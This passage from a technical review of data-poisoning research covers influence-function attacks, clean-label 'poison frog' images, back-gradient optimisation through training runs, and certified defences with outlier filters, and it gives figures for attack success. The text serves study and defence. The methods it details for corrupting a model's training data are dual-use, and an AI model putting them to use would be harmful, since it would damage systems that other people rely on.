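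The defence also depends on the trusted examples. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training data into a part for training and a part for checking, cannot replace them because the poisoning points end up in both parts. The procedure may then favour a $\lambda$ that fits those points well. A larger trusted set can also help the attacker, who in this worst case sees it and can use it to compute poisoning points that work better on new data. In the 2023 experiments with re-tuning, a smaller trusted set gave lower test error on digits and clothes but higher error on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs.

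A defender with trusted examples could also train a classifier on those alone, which no poisoning point could affect. The 2021 experiments do not test this with their 171 trusted examples. For handwritten digits it would be a strong baseline, since Biggio and colleagues' SVMs reached errors of 2–5% with only 100 clean training images.

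## Influence functions and the last layer of a deep network (2017)

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) poisoned a classifier similar to the one Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used in their dog and fish experiments four years later. The attack targets a single test image. It alters the training photographs but keeps their correct labels, whereas the attacks on SVMs and LASSO relied on false labels.

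Koh and Liang mainly wanted to explain a model's predictions by finding the training examples most responsible for them, and poisoning was only one use of their method. They used influence functions, which statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model.

### From a training example to a test loss

An influence function predicts how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Suppose that a training example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the learner minimises

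$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

Differentiating the optimality condition, as for the implicit gradient, shows that the trained parameters move at a rate of $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss, including any penalty. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ changes at a rate of

$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

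Deleting $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal I/n$, with no retraining.

In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss on an example is proportional to the model's error on it, so ambiguous and mislabelled examples tend to have the most influence.

A poisoner wants to alter an example instead of reweighting it. If the input $x$ of example $z$ changes slightly, the gradient of the test loss with respect to $x$ is

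$$g=-\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang point out that for continuous features this leads to the same attack as the earlier derivations from the optimality conditions. Reweighting also covers changes that cannot be made gradually, such as replacing one word or label with another, by moving weight from the old example to the new one. They did not test attacks that use such changes.

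### Avoiding the Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang's classifier for the ten handwritten digits has 7,840 weights, so its Hessian has 61 million entries. The Hessian of a deep network with 20 million weights would have $4\times10^{14}$ entries.

As in Mei and Zhu's attack, the inverse Hessian is needed only to compute a single vector, which is then used for all training examples. Here that vector is $s=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$. Koh and Liang compute it from Hessian-vector products. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes when the parameters move in the direction $v$. Standard software can calculate this rate for one example in about the same time as a gradient, without building $H$.

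Two methods compute $H^{-1}v$ from such products. The conjugate gradient method minimises $\tfrac12t^\top Ht-v^\top t$ over $t$, and the minimiser is $H^{-1}v$. Each step needs one product $Ht$, and so one pass through the training data.

The other way is to start with $u=v$ and repeat the update

$$u\leftarrow v+(I-H)\,u,$$

which converges to $H^{-1}v$ if the loss is scaled so that no eigenvalue of $H$ exceeds 1. With a single parameter, $H=0.5$ and $v=1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. To save time, each update can use the Hessian of one randomly chosen example in place of $H$. On the digits, ten runs of 5,000 updates each gave accurate results, although the training set had 55,000 images.

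### One altered photograph in 1,800

Koh and Liang trained a classifier on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The classifier used Inception v3, a deep network that others had already trained. They retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's 2,048 features $\phi(x)$ into a decision. This is logistic regression on those features, so the training problem is convex.

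The attack reaches the deep network only in part. A photograph can affect the trained weights only through its features, so the gradient splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{test}}}{\partial x}=J^\top\,\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{test}}}{\partial \phi(x)}.$$

The second factor is the poisoning gradient for logistic regression, with features in place of inputs. The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The attacker computes $J$ by differentiating through the frozen layers and uses it to find effective pixel changes.

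The attack runs for 100 steps. At each step, the attacker moves every pixel of the chosen training image by 0.02 in the direction that raises the loss on the target, and then retrains the last layer. The altered image must always keep the same 8-bit representation as the original, so each colour value must still round to the same one of 256 levels. The changes are therefore smaller than one level and too small to see.

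Before the attack, the classifier was right on 591 of 600 test images. Koh and Liang attacked each of these separately, with its own poisoned training set:

| Altered training images | Share of the training set | Test predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 335 of 591 (57%) |
| 2 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 590 of 591 |

One altered image could also affect several targets. Koh and Liang collected 30 photographs of Koh's dog and altered a single training image to raise the average loss on them, which flipped 16 of the 30 predictions. That image showed both a dog and a fish, and the classifier was less confident about it than about any other training image.

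The pixel limit makes the changes invisible, but it also makes the attack hard to carry out, because saving the altered photograph as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the changes away. The attacker would have to supply unrounded values directly to the training program, which someone who only posts pictures online cannot do. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe Koh and Liang's limit as 2 levels out of 255. That is looser than the limit in the original paper, and changes of that size would largely survive rounding.

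The alterations are much easier to detect in the features than in the pixels. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about that whole distance when measured in the 2,048 features. Koh and Liang note that a defender might therefore catch the attack by examining the features.

### Why so few images were enough

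Shafahi and colleagues attacked the same network and task without influence functions. To make the classifier call a particular fish a dog, they started from a photograph $b$ of a dog and looked for an image that resembles $b$ in its pixels but the target $t$ in its features:

$$\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2.$$

A person would correctly label the resulting image as a dog. When the last layer learns that label, the boundary turns to put the image on the dog side, and the target usually ends up there too because its features are almost the same. Adding one such image succeeded against all 1,099 targets, and accuracy on other test images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. In *MetaPoison* (2020), the same kind of experiment with a different frozen network succeeded on all ten fish tested.

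Koh and Liang altered an existing image under a tighter pixel limit, so comparing their 57% with the simpler attack's 100% is not quite fair to them. But the simpler attack has a practical advantage. It requires the frozen network and the target image but no knowledge of the victim's training data, whereas Koh and Liang's gradient depends on the whole training set.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute their perfect score to the last layer having more weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801), which lets it fit every label, including the one on the poisoned image. They do not expect perfect success on such tasks in general. Koh and Liang likewise expected their attack to get harder with more training examples, because it pushes an image in a direction in which the other images vary little.

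### When the estimates match retraining

For convex models, influence functions are accurate when deleting an example barely changes the Hessian. This usually holds when there are many more examples than parameters, or when regularisation is strong. Koh and Liang's digit classifier had seven times as many training images as weights, and the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes after retraining.

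Influence functions can be inaccurate when there is little data, as in the two-point example of logistic regression. The trained weight is 0.675, and deleting the positive point lowers it by 0.274. The influence function predicts a fall of $0.337/1.447\approx0.233$, which is 15% too small because the Hessian of 1.447 still includes 0.224 from the deleted point. Without that contribution, the prediction is $0.337/1.223\approx0.276$, which is almost exact.

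Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, turned this correction into a general method and tested it on several data sets, including the 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features each. On those images, the ordinary influence function underestimated the effect of deleting training images unless regularisation was strong. It also underestimated the effect of removing a mislabelled image that an attacker had planted in another data set, so a defender who uses influence functions to screen for poison may miss some of it. The error matters less to Koh and Liang's attacker, who uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient and retrains after every step.

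SVMs need a different correction. The hinge loss has a second derivative of zero on both sides of its corner, so the Hessian contains only the penalty term. The formula therefore omits the response of the margin support vectors, and it considerably overestimated influence in Koh and Liang's test. When they replaced the hinge with a close, smooth approximation, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

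### Networks trained in full

When every layer of a network is trained, the loss is not convex, and training often stops before reaching a minimum. The Hessian may then have negative eigenvalues. Koh and Liang added a damping constant to its diagonal to make it invertible. On a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, their predictions still had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining.

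Correlations were much lower for larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found a correlation of 0.95 for a similarly small network on handwritten digits, but only 0.24 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15. Results also varied with the test image and with weight decay, the usual name for a squared penalty in neural networks. Without weight decay, the small network's correlation fell to 0.41.

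These comparisons continued training from the existing weights after deleting an example. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, also retrained from the original starting point. For five networks trained on digits, the correlations with influence estimates ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, though each rests on only 20 deleted examples. They traced most of the mismatch to three causes:

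- Retraining from the start can end at a different minimum.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to the existing weights.
- Further training changes an unfinished network even if no example is missing.

They argue that influence functions are good at estimating something narrower, which is how the network would change if it had to fit one example less well while keeping its weights and other predictions nearly the same. The correlations for that quantity were between 0.81 and 0.99. This may be enough to find mislabelled data, but a poisoner whose victim trains a new network needs to know the result of the full training run.

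Chance also makes that result hard to predict. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this in a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Random starting weights and data order caused 3.43 times as much variance in the network's outputs as the choice of training subset did. By their formula, even a perfect prediction of the average effect would correlate at only about 0.48 with the results of single training runs. Some of the low correlations in earlier studies may therefore be due to noisy retraining rather than bad estimates.

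Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed this noise by fixing the starting weights and the data order, and calculated the exact influence by differentiating through every training step. For networks of the same type on CIFAR-10, their predictions of the effect of deleting a random 1% of the data correlated at 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with about 0.25 for earlier approximations. Those approximations estimate the average effect over many runs, so the test was harder for them. The exact calculation for each test example takes three to five times as long as training the network. The training procedure also often has to be modified to make it smooth enough.

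The exact method did not carry over to a full training run of a language model. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch, and the calculation overflowed. After they limited the size of the intermediate values, the correlation with retraining was only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 training steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. But the ranking of individual blocks of training text hardly carried over to runs with other random seeds (correlations of at most 0.09). This is a serious obstacle for a poisoner, who normally cannot choose the victim's seed.

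Influence estimates still contain some information about large networks. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed particular facts and grammatical constructions from the training text of GPT-2-type models to check where the models had learned them. The examples that three common approximations ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or construction. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) justify influence functions theoretically without assuming convexity, by deriving them from the problem of predicting how the data affect the distribution of possible training runs.

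### Retraining one layer or all of them

Koh and Liang's experiment is good evidence about systems that reuse a public network and train only a new last layer on a small data set, a common way to build a classifier with limited resources. An attacker can download the same frozen layers and calculate exactly which features an altered image will have in the victim's system. High accuracy did not protect the classifier, which labelled 98.5% of test images correctly before the attack.

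The experiment leaves open whether the attack would work if the other layers could change too. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with their own method on a smaller network and CIFAR-10. A single poisoned image failed because retraining adjusted the early layers until the image's features again resembled those of its own class. They needed about 50 poisoned images, each blended with a faint copy of the target, to succeed roughly 60% of the time. Their victim network was still not trained from scratch, since it started from weights trained on clean data and made only ten passes through the poisoned set.

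## Differentiating through training to poison small neural networks (2017)

Koh and Liang's attack retrains only the last layer of a network. Later in 2017, in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio, Paudice and colleagues aimed to poison networks whose layers all learn from the poisoned data. Their attack computes its gradient by differentiating through the training run, one update at a time, whereas earlier attacks derived theirs from the optimality conditions.

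### Two obstacles

The optimality conditions hold exactly only when training has fully converged. In practice, training stops once the gradient is small enough, or earlier still for neural networks, and the implicit gradient is then for a model that the victim doesn't have. Domke (2012) had the same problem in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling* when fitting models that remove noise from images. Domke tried stopping thresholds from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-8}$ on a small problem and found that thresholds looser than $10^{-4}$ gave bad search directions.

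The other obstacle is that storing the Hessian for $p$ parameters takes memory proportional to $p^2$, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. Logistic regression on images of $28\times28$ pixels has 785 parameters, so its Hessian takes up about 2.5 MB at four bytes per entry. The largest network in the 2017 experiments has about 450,000 parameters. Its Hessian would take up about 810 GB, and inverting it would take about 190 million times as many operations as inverting the one for logistic regression.

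Hessian-vector products, which Koh and Liang also used, avoid building the Hessian matrix. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that the older attacks then need less computation but still require the training problem to be solved almost exactly. For neural networks, solving it that precisely is harder than avoiding the matrix.

### Working backwards through the updates

The remedy is to stop training after a fixed number of steps, $T$, whether or not it has converged. With plain gradient descent and a step size of $\eta$, each step is

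$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta O_L(\theta_t, x_c).$$

The final parameters are then an ordinary function of the poisoning point $x_c$, built from $T$ simple updates, and the chain rule applies to it. The poisoning point affects each update directly. It also affects it indirectly, through the parameters that the earlier updates produced. To add up all these effects, the attacker works from the last update to the first:

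1. Train the model for $T$ steps and keep only the final parameters $\theta$.
2. Set a vector $a$ to the gradient of the validation loss with respect to $\theta$, and a vector $d$ to zero.
3. Subtract $\eta\,\big(\tfrac{\partial}{\partial x_c}\nabla_\theta O_L\big)^{\!\top} a$ from $d$. This adds the direct effect of the poisoning point on one update.
4. Replace $a$ with $a - \eta H a$, so that it measures how the validation loss depends on the parameters one step earlier.
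5. Undo the update by replacing $\theta$ with $\theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta O_L(\theta, x_c)$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until all $T$ updates are undone.

At the end of the backward pass, $d$ is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poisoning point. The attacker uses it to move the point and then retrains, as in the SVM attack. Steps 3 and 4 need only products of second derivatives with a vector, so the backward pass takes time proportional to $T$, as training does. Muñoz-González and colleagues call the method back-gradient optimisation.

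The 2017 paper credits two earlier works with the technique. Domke showed how to differentiate through a fixed number of training steps, but kept all the intermediate parameters in memory. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, instead recovered them by running training in reverse. They wanted to tune settings such as the step size, and observed that the training data can be treated as another setting. They demonstrated this by starting from ten blank images, one for each digit, and adjusting the pixels until a model trained on those images did well on 10,000 validation images. A poisoner uses the same gradient to raise the validation error instead of lowering it.

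### When the reversal is exact

The algorithm of Muñoz-González and colleagues reverses gradient descent only approximately, although they write that descent with a fixed step size can be traced back exactly. To undo a step, the algorithm adds the gradient at the parameters after the step, whereas the original update subtracted the gradient at the parameters before it.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) prove in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that a gradient descent step has an exact inverse if the step size is below $1/L$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. But computing this inverse requires solving another minimisation problem for every step.

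The error of the approximate reversal depends on the step size $\eta$ and the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, along a direction with curvature $h$, a training step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$, and the reversal multiplies it by $1+\eta h$. A training step followed by its reversal therefore leaves a fraction $1-(\eta h)^2$ of the original distance. Reversing 60 steps recovers 99% of the original distance if $\eta h$ is 0.01, but only 9% if it is 0.2.

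Maclaurin and colleagues worked with gradient descent with momentum, which can be reversed exactly in principle. There the parameters move with a velocity $v$, and each step is

$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\,\nabla_\theta O_L(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha v_{t+1}.$$

Subtracting $\alpha v_{t+1}$ from the current parameters gives the previous ones. Recovering the previous velocity then uses the gradient at those parameters and requires dividing by $\gamma$, which is impossible for plain gradient descent because $\gamma = 0$.

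Rounding errors spoil even the momentum version. Each division by $\gamma$ magnifies earlier errors, by a factor of about 1.4 billion over 200 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$. Maclaurin and colleagues report that the simple reversal "fails utterly" on a real computer. They fixed it by storing the digits that each multiplication by $\gamma$ would otherwise discard. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this takes about 0.15 bits per parameter per step, roughly 1/200 of the storage needed for the whole path. Some storage is unavoidable because training brings many different starting points to nearly the same end point, which erases information about where it began.

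### The two-point example again

The earlier logistic regression example, with a positive training point at 1, a negative one at −1 and $\mu = 1$, shows how an inexact reversal affects the gradient. Full training gives a weight of 0.675, and the implicit gradient for the positive point is 0.129.

Suppose that the victim instead takes three steps of size 0.5 from a starting weight of 0. The weight goes to 0.5, then 0.628, then 0.662. The attacker can estimate in several ways how this last weight responds when the positive point moves:

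| Method | Weights, from last to first | Estimated response |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass with the stored path | 0.662, 0.628, 0.5, 0 | 0.156 |
| Backward pass with the published reversal | 0.662, 0.652, 0.636, 0.608 | 0.130 |
| Implicit gradient formula at the last weight | 0.662 | 0.132 |

The first figure is the true response of the three-step model. It follows the chain rule strictly by evaluating the second derivatives at the weight before each update, while the published algorithm uses the weight after it. The reversal should return to 0 but reaches only 0.608, and its estimate is no better than the implicit gradient's.

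The two estimates are close because, when the reversed path barely leaves the minimum, step 4 multiplies by almost the same matrix each time and the backward pass adds up the series $\eta\,[I + (I-\eta H) + (I-\eta H)^2 + \dots]$. This series converges to $H^{-1}$, a fact that Koh and Liang's repeated update also relies on. So a bad reversal near a minimum still produces something like the implicit gradient, which is a reasonable guide for a convex model. This does not hold for a network that stops far from any minimum. Smaller steps make the reversal more accurate, and with 150 steps of size 0.01 it gets back to about 0.02 in this example.

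Stopping early introduces its own error if the victim trains for longer than the attacker assumed. In the example, the response drops from 0.156 after three steps to 0.129 after full training. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (Mehra and Hamm, 2019) tested several methods on small artificial bilevel problems with known solutions. Differentiating through ten or fewer steps of the inner problem led to wrong answers, while about 100 steps led to the right one.

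### How much memory the reversal saved

Maclaurin and colleagues had in mind models with about 1 GB of parameters and tens of thousands of updates, for which storing the path would take tens of terabytes. The 2017 experiments were far smaller. The following comparison uses a network with 450,000 parameters and assumes 200 training steps:

| Method | Needs converged training | Memory grows with | Approximate memory |
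|---|---|---|---|
| Invert the Hessian | yes | $p^2$ | 810 GB |
| Use Hessian-vector products | yes | $p$ | a few MB |
| Store the whole path | no | $pT$ | 360 MB |
| Store some steps and recompute the rest | no | $p\sqrt{T}$ | 50 MB |
| Reverse the updates | no | $p$ | a few MB |

Any ordinary computer of the time could have stored the whole path, so approximating it to save memory, as the attack did, was unnecessary. For the smallest network in the experiments, which has about 570 parameters, 200 steps take up less than half a megabyte.

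*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (2017) derives essentially the same backward pass without requiring reversible updates. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, likewise warns that reversal is numerically unstable. It describes checkpointing, which stores only some steps, as a general alternative that roughly doubles the computation.

### Spam and ransomware

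Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked three classifiers on two security tasks: logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier trained with the squared loss) and a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 units. The first task was spam detection on Spambase, using 54 features that each record whether a particular word is present in an email. The second was to distinguish 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, from 549 harmless programs, using 400 features that record actions such as changes to the file system.

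For each task, the team drew ten random splits with 100 training examples and 400 validation examples, and tested on the rest. The attacker knew everything about the victim and added up to 20 poisoning points, each of which began as a copy of a training example with its label flipped. The backward pass covered 200 steps for the network, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline.

On Spambase, a poisoning budget of about 15% raised the error of both linear classifiers to about 30% and that of the network to about 25%. For comparison, a filter that lets every message through would misclassify 39% of this collection. On the ransomware task, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

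These results show that the attack can seriously damage a model whose training problem is not convex, but they are weaker evidence about real filters. With 100 training examples, each poisoning point has a large effect, as in the first SVM experiments. The features are also all 0 or 1, whereas gradient ascent passes through fractional values, so an attacker would have to round the result before turning it into an email or a program. The team compared its attack with random label flips only in the later experiments on digits, so it is unclear how much of the damage on these two tasks came from the false labels alone.

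### Which points transferred

The team then tested an attacker who knows the training data but not the learning algorithm. This attacker computes poisoning points against one of the three classifiers as a surrogate model and uses them against the other two. The outcome depended on the direction:

| Surrogate model | Effect on the other linear classifier | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression or Adaline | about as strong as a direct attack | weaker, but still noticeable |

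Points computed against the network did much less harm to either linear classifier. An attacker who has to guess the algorithm would therefore do better starting from a linear model, even if the victim might be using a small network. This fits Demontis and colleagues' later explanation of why smoother surrogates work better.

The attacker in this test had the victim's exact training set but did not know its learning algorithm. Xiao and colleagues had earlier tested an attacker on PDF malware who knew the algorithm but had only surrogate data. Neither experiment covers an attacker who has to guess both the algorithm and the data.

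### Ten digits instead of two classes

Earlier attacks in this line dealt with two classes, where a wrong answer can only be the other class. With ten classes, the attacker may also care which wrong answer the model gives. Muñoz-González and colleagues call an attack "error-generic" if the attacker accepts any mistake and "error-specific" if the attacker wants particular ones. The error-generic attacker maximises the validation loss, as in the earlier attacks. The error-specific attacker replaces the true validation labels with the desired false ones and minimises the loss on them.

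The victim in both experiments was a logistic regression classifier for all ten MNIST digits, trained on 1,000 images. The backward pass covered 60 steps. In the error-generic attack, adding up to 60 poisoning points, or just under 6% of the enlarged training set, almost doubled the error. Random label flips raised it much less. The error rose fairly evenly across the digits, although some, such as 5, were easier to attack.

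In the error-specific attack, the attacker wanted the model to classify 8s as 3s. The validation set contained only 8s labelled as 3s, and the poisoning points started as 3s labelled 8 or 8s labelled 3. With up to 40 poisoning points, less than 4% of the training set, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%, and the error on 3s rose slightly. The percentage understates the attack, because the points were meant to distort the boundary between two digits, and a random sample of 1,000 digits contains only about 200 clean examples of those two combined.

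Mehra and Hamm repeated both experiments with other ways of solving the bilevel problem. One was the implicit gradient, computed approximately with Hessian-vector products. Their own method drops the requirement that training has converged and instead penalises the attacker's objective for any remaining training gradient, with a penalty that grows over time. They list the 2017 results next to theirs (all figures are percentages, and their model had an error of 13% without poisoning):

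| Measure and poisoning budget | Label flips | Back-gradient (2017) | Implicit gradient | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error, 1% | 13.3 | 15 | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Test error, 3% | 14.8 | 18 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Test error, 6% | 15.4 | 21 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| 8s read as 3s, 1% | 7.8 | 10 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| 8s read as 3s, 4% | 24.4 | 35 | 60.0 | 61.2 |

The implicit gradient, which back-gradient optimisation was meant to replace, did about twice as much additional damage on this convex model. Better gradients may not explain the whole gap, because Mehra and Hamm moved all 60 points together over 5,000 rounds, while the 2017 attack optimised one point at a time. They also trained their own version of the victim model. Still, the 2017 figures are only a loose lower bound on the damage an attacker with the same budget can do to logistic regression.

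### A convolutional network with 450,000 parameters

The last experiment tested the claim in the paper's title by attacking a convolutional network, a deep network designed for images. The network had more than 450,000 parameters, and the attack accounted for the updates in every layer. To keep the computation manageable, the team used only the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 training images and 2,000 each for validation and testing. They added 10 poisoning points, went through the whole set twice, and repeated this on five random splits. For comparison, they attacked logistic regression in the same setting.

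| Victim | Random label flips | Optimised poisoning points |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | no substantial effect | slight rise in error, not significant |
| Logistic regression (2% error when clean) | 2.1% error | 4.3% error |

The same poisoning budget more than doubled the error of logistic regression but had almost no effect on the network. The poisoning points also did not transfer between the two models. Those computed against logistic regression had no effect on the network, and those computed against the network affected logistic regression about as much as random label flips.

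Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude cautiously that deep networks seem more resilient, at least in this simple case and with less than 1% of the data poisoned. The experiment can't show whether the network was resilient or the attack was weak, and the poisoned images give some reason to suspect a weak attack. The images aimed at logistic regression had visibly changed, while those aimed at the network looked identical to the originals. The team suggests that the shape of the network's decision function may explain this, since tiny changes to an image can also fool a trained network. But the poisoned images, unlike those that fool a trained network, caused no significant damage. A barely changed image with a false label is little more than a label flip, and the images made for the network also behaved like label flips when used against logistic regression.

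The 2017 paper tested the attack on a convolutional network, although *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of poisoning and backdoor attacks, states that the method was applied only to a single-layer network. Among the neural networks tested, the attack seriously harmed only those with a single hidden layer of 10 units. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) contradicts the stronger reading of this result, that deep networks resist this kind of attack. It reports that an attack which differentiates through training cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.4% to 78% with 2.5% of the training data poisoned.

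## How much damage is possible at most (2017–2026)

A model or defence that withstands one attack, as Muñoz-González and colleagues' convolutional network did, may still fail against a better one. Defenders would therefore prefer an upper bound on the damage that also covers attacks not yet invented. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated such bounds in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* for linear classifiers trained after outliers are removed from the data.

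### A ceiling and an attack from one calculation

In this setting, the attacker knows the $n$ clean training examples and the training procedure, and adds $\epsilon n$ poisoning points. A budget of $\epsilon = 0.3$ means 30 poisoning points for every 100 clean examples. The victim sanitises the data by discarding every point outside a feasible set $\mathcal F$ and trains on the rest.

To get a ceiling, pick any model $\theta$. The attacker can hurt this particular model most by placing all the poisoning points at the feasible position where its loss is highest. Its total loss, counted per clean example, is then

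$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{tr}}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

Training selects the model with the lowest total loss, so the victim's model cannot have a total loss above $U(\theta)$, whatever the attacker does. Losses are never negative, so the victim's loss on the clean examples cannot exceed $U(\theta)$ either. Every $\theta$ gives an upper bound, and the $\theta$ with the lowest $U$ gives the tightest one.

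The algorithm lowers $U$ in rounds. In each round, it finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that point. After $\epsilon n$ rounds, it has an upper bound on the worst-case loss and a candidate attack consisting of the $\epsilon n$ points it found. Training on the clean data plus these points gives a total loss that an attacker can cause, which is a lower bound on the worst case. For a convex loss and a fixed feasible set, Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the two bounds approach each other as the number of rounds grows.

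The four clean points from the one-dimensional SVM example (positive at 1 and 2, negative at −1 and −2) show how much the maximum damage depends on the filter. Suppose the attacker adds one point, so $\epsilon = 0.25$, and the SVM has no penalty on its weight. The class means of the clean points are 1.5 and −1.5.

| Points that pass the filter | A model with the lowest $U$ | Ceiling on the average clean hinge loss |
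|---|---|---|
| Any label, anywhere from −2 to 2 | $w=1$, $b=0$ | 0.75 |
| Within 2 of their own class mean | $w=1$, $b=0$ | 0.375 |
| Within 1 of their own class mean | $w=2$, $b=0$ | 0 |

Under the strictest filter, a positive point must lie at 0.5 or above and a negative one at −0.5 or below. The model with $w=2$ has zero loss on all such points, so no attack that passes the filter can cause any loss.

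This ceiling applies to new data only if two approximations hold. First, the loss on the clean training set must be close to the loss on test data, which requires a large data set and a suitably regularised model. Second, the filter must remove little of the clean data, because the calculation assumes that the victim keeps all of it. The second approximation may not hold. To illustrate their filters, Steinhardt and colleagues set each threshold at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which would discard 30% of it. The ceiling is also too high whenever the trained model fails to fit the poisoning points, because their loss is included in it.

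### Images held, text did not

The experiments combined two filters. The sphere filter removes points too far from the centroid (the mean) of their class. The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two centroids, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. The first tests used "oracle" filters, which relied on the true centroids, so the attacker could not influence them. Real defenders don't know the true centroids, but if an attack gets past an oracle filter, an ordinary one is unlikely to do better.

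With the oracle defence, two image tasks were nearly immune to poisoning: telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart (MNIST 1–7, with 13,007 training images) and telling dogs from fish (Dogfish, Koh and Liang's task with 1,800 photographs). Even at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the upper bound on the average hinge loss stayed below 0.1. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate was certified to be at most 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. The worst attack the team found caused an error of 4%.

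The candidate attack nearly reached the ceiling on both tasks, and it put most of its points close to a single position on the edge of the feasible set. Gradient ascent on the position of each point, as in the attacks of 2012 and 2015, did less damage and seemed to get stuck in local optima. (In a footnote, the team adds that Mei and Zhu had told them that their claim of a convex attack problem was wrong.)

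Text was far easier to poison. The IMDB data set contains 25,000 reviews, each described by counts of 89,527 words. Adding 3% poisoned reviews raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though all of them had to get past the oracle. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words. Each one gives the attacker another dimension to move in without increasing the distance between the classes. The ceiling for text was also well above the best attack. Word counts have to be whole numbers, a restriction the team applied when building the attack but not when calculating the ceiling.

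A real filter has to estimate the centroids from data that may already contain poison. The feasible set then depends on the attack, so the proof that the upper and lower bounds meet no longer applies. For the two image tasks, the team could still certify resilience up to a budget of about 5%. With a 30% budget, the attacker could move a centroid far enough to rotate the slab and let through points that the oracle would have rejected. Error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the photographs.

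In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) then showed that outlier removal can fail with much less poisoned data. They tested attacks designed to evade filters against five common kinds of outlier detector. With 3% poisoned data, the error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of about 4,100 emails for spam detection, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. MNIST 1–7 was barely affected, as the 2017 upper bounds had implied. Older attacks, which were not designed with filters in mind, were ineffective. Outlier detection relies on bad points differing from the rest, but an attacker who controls many points can coordinate them so that each looks ordinary.

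Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation can make a victim more vulnerable, because a more constrained model is less able to fit a few poisoning points without changing its predictions on other data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that re-tuning the regularisation weight gave protection, which seems to conflict with this result, but their defender had trusted examples to tune it on.

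### What makes a data set hard to poison

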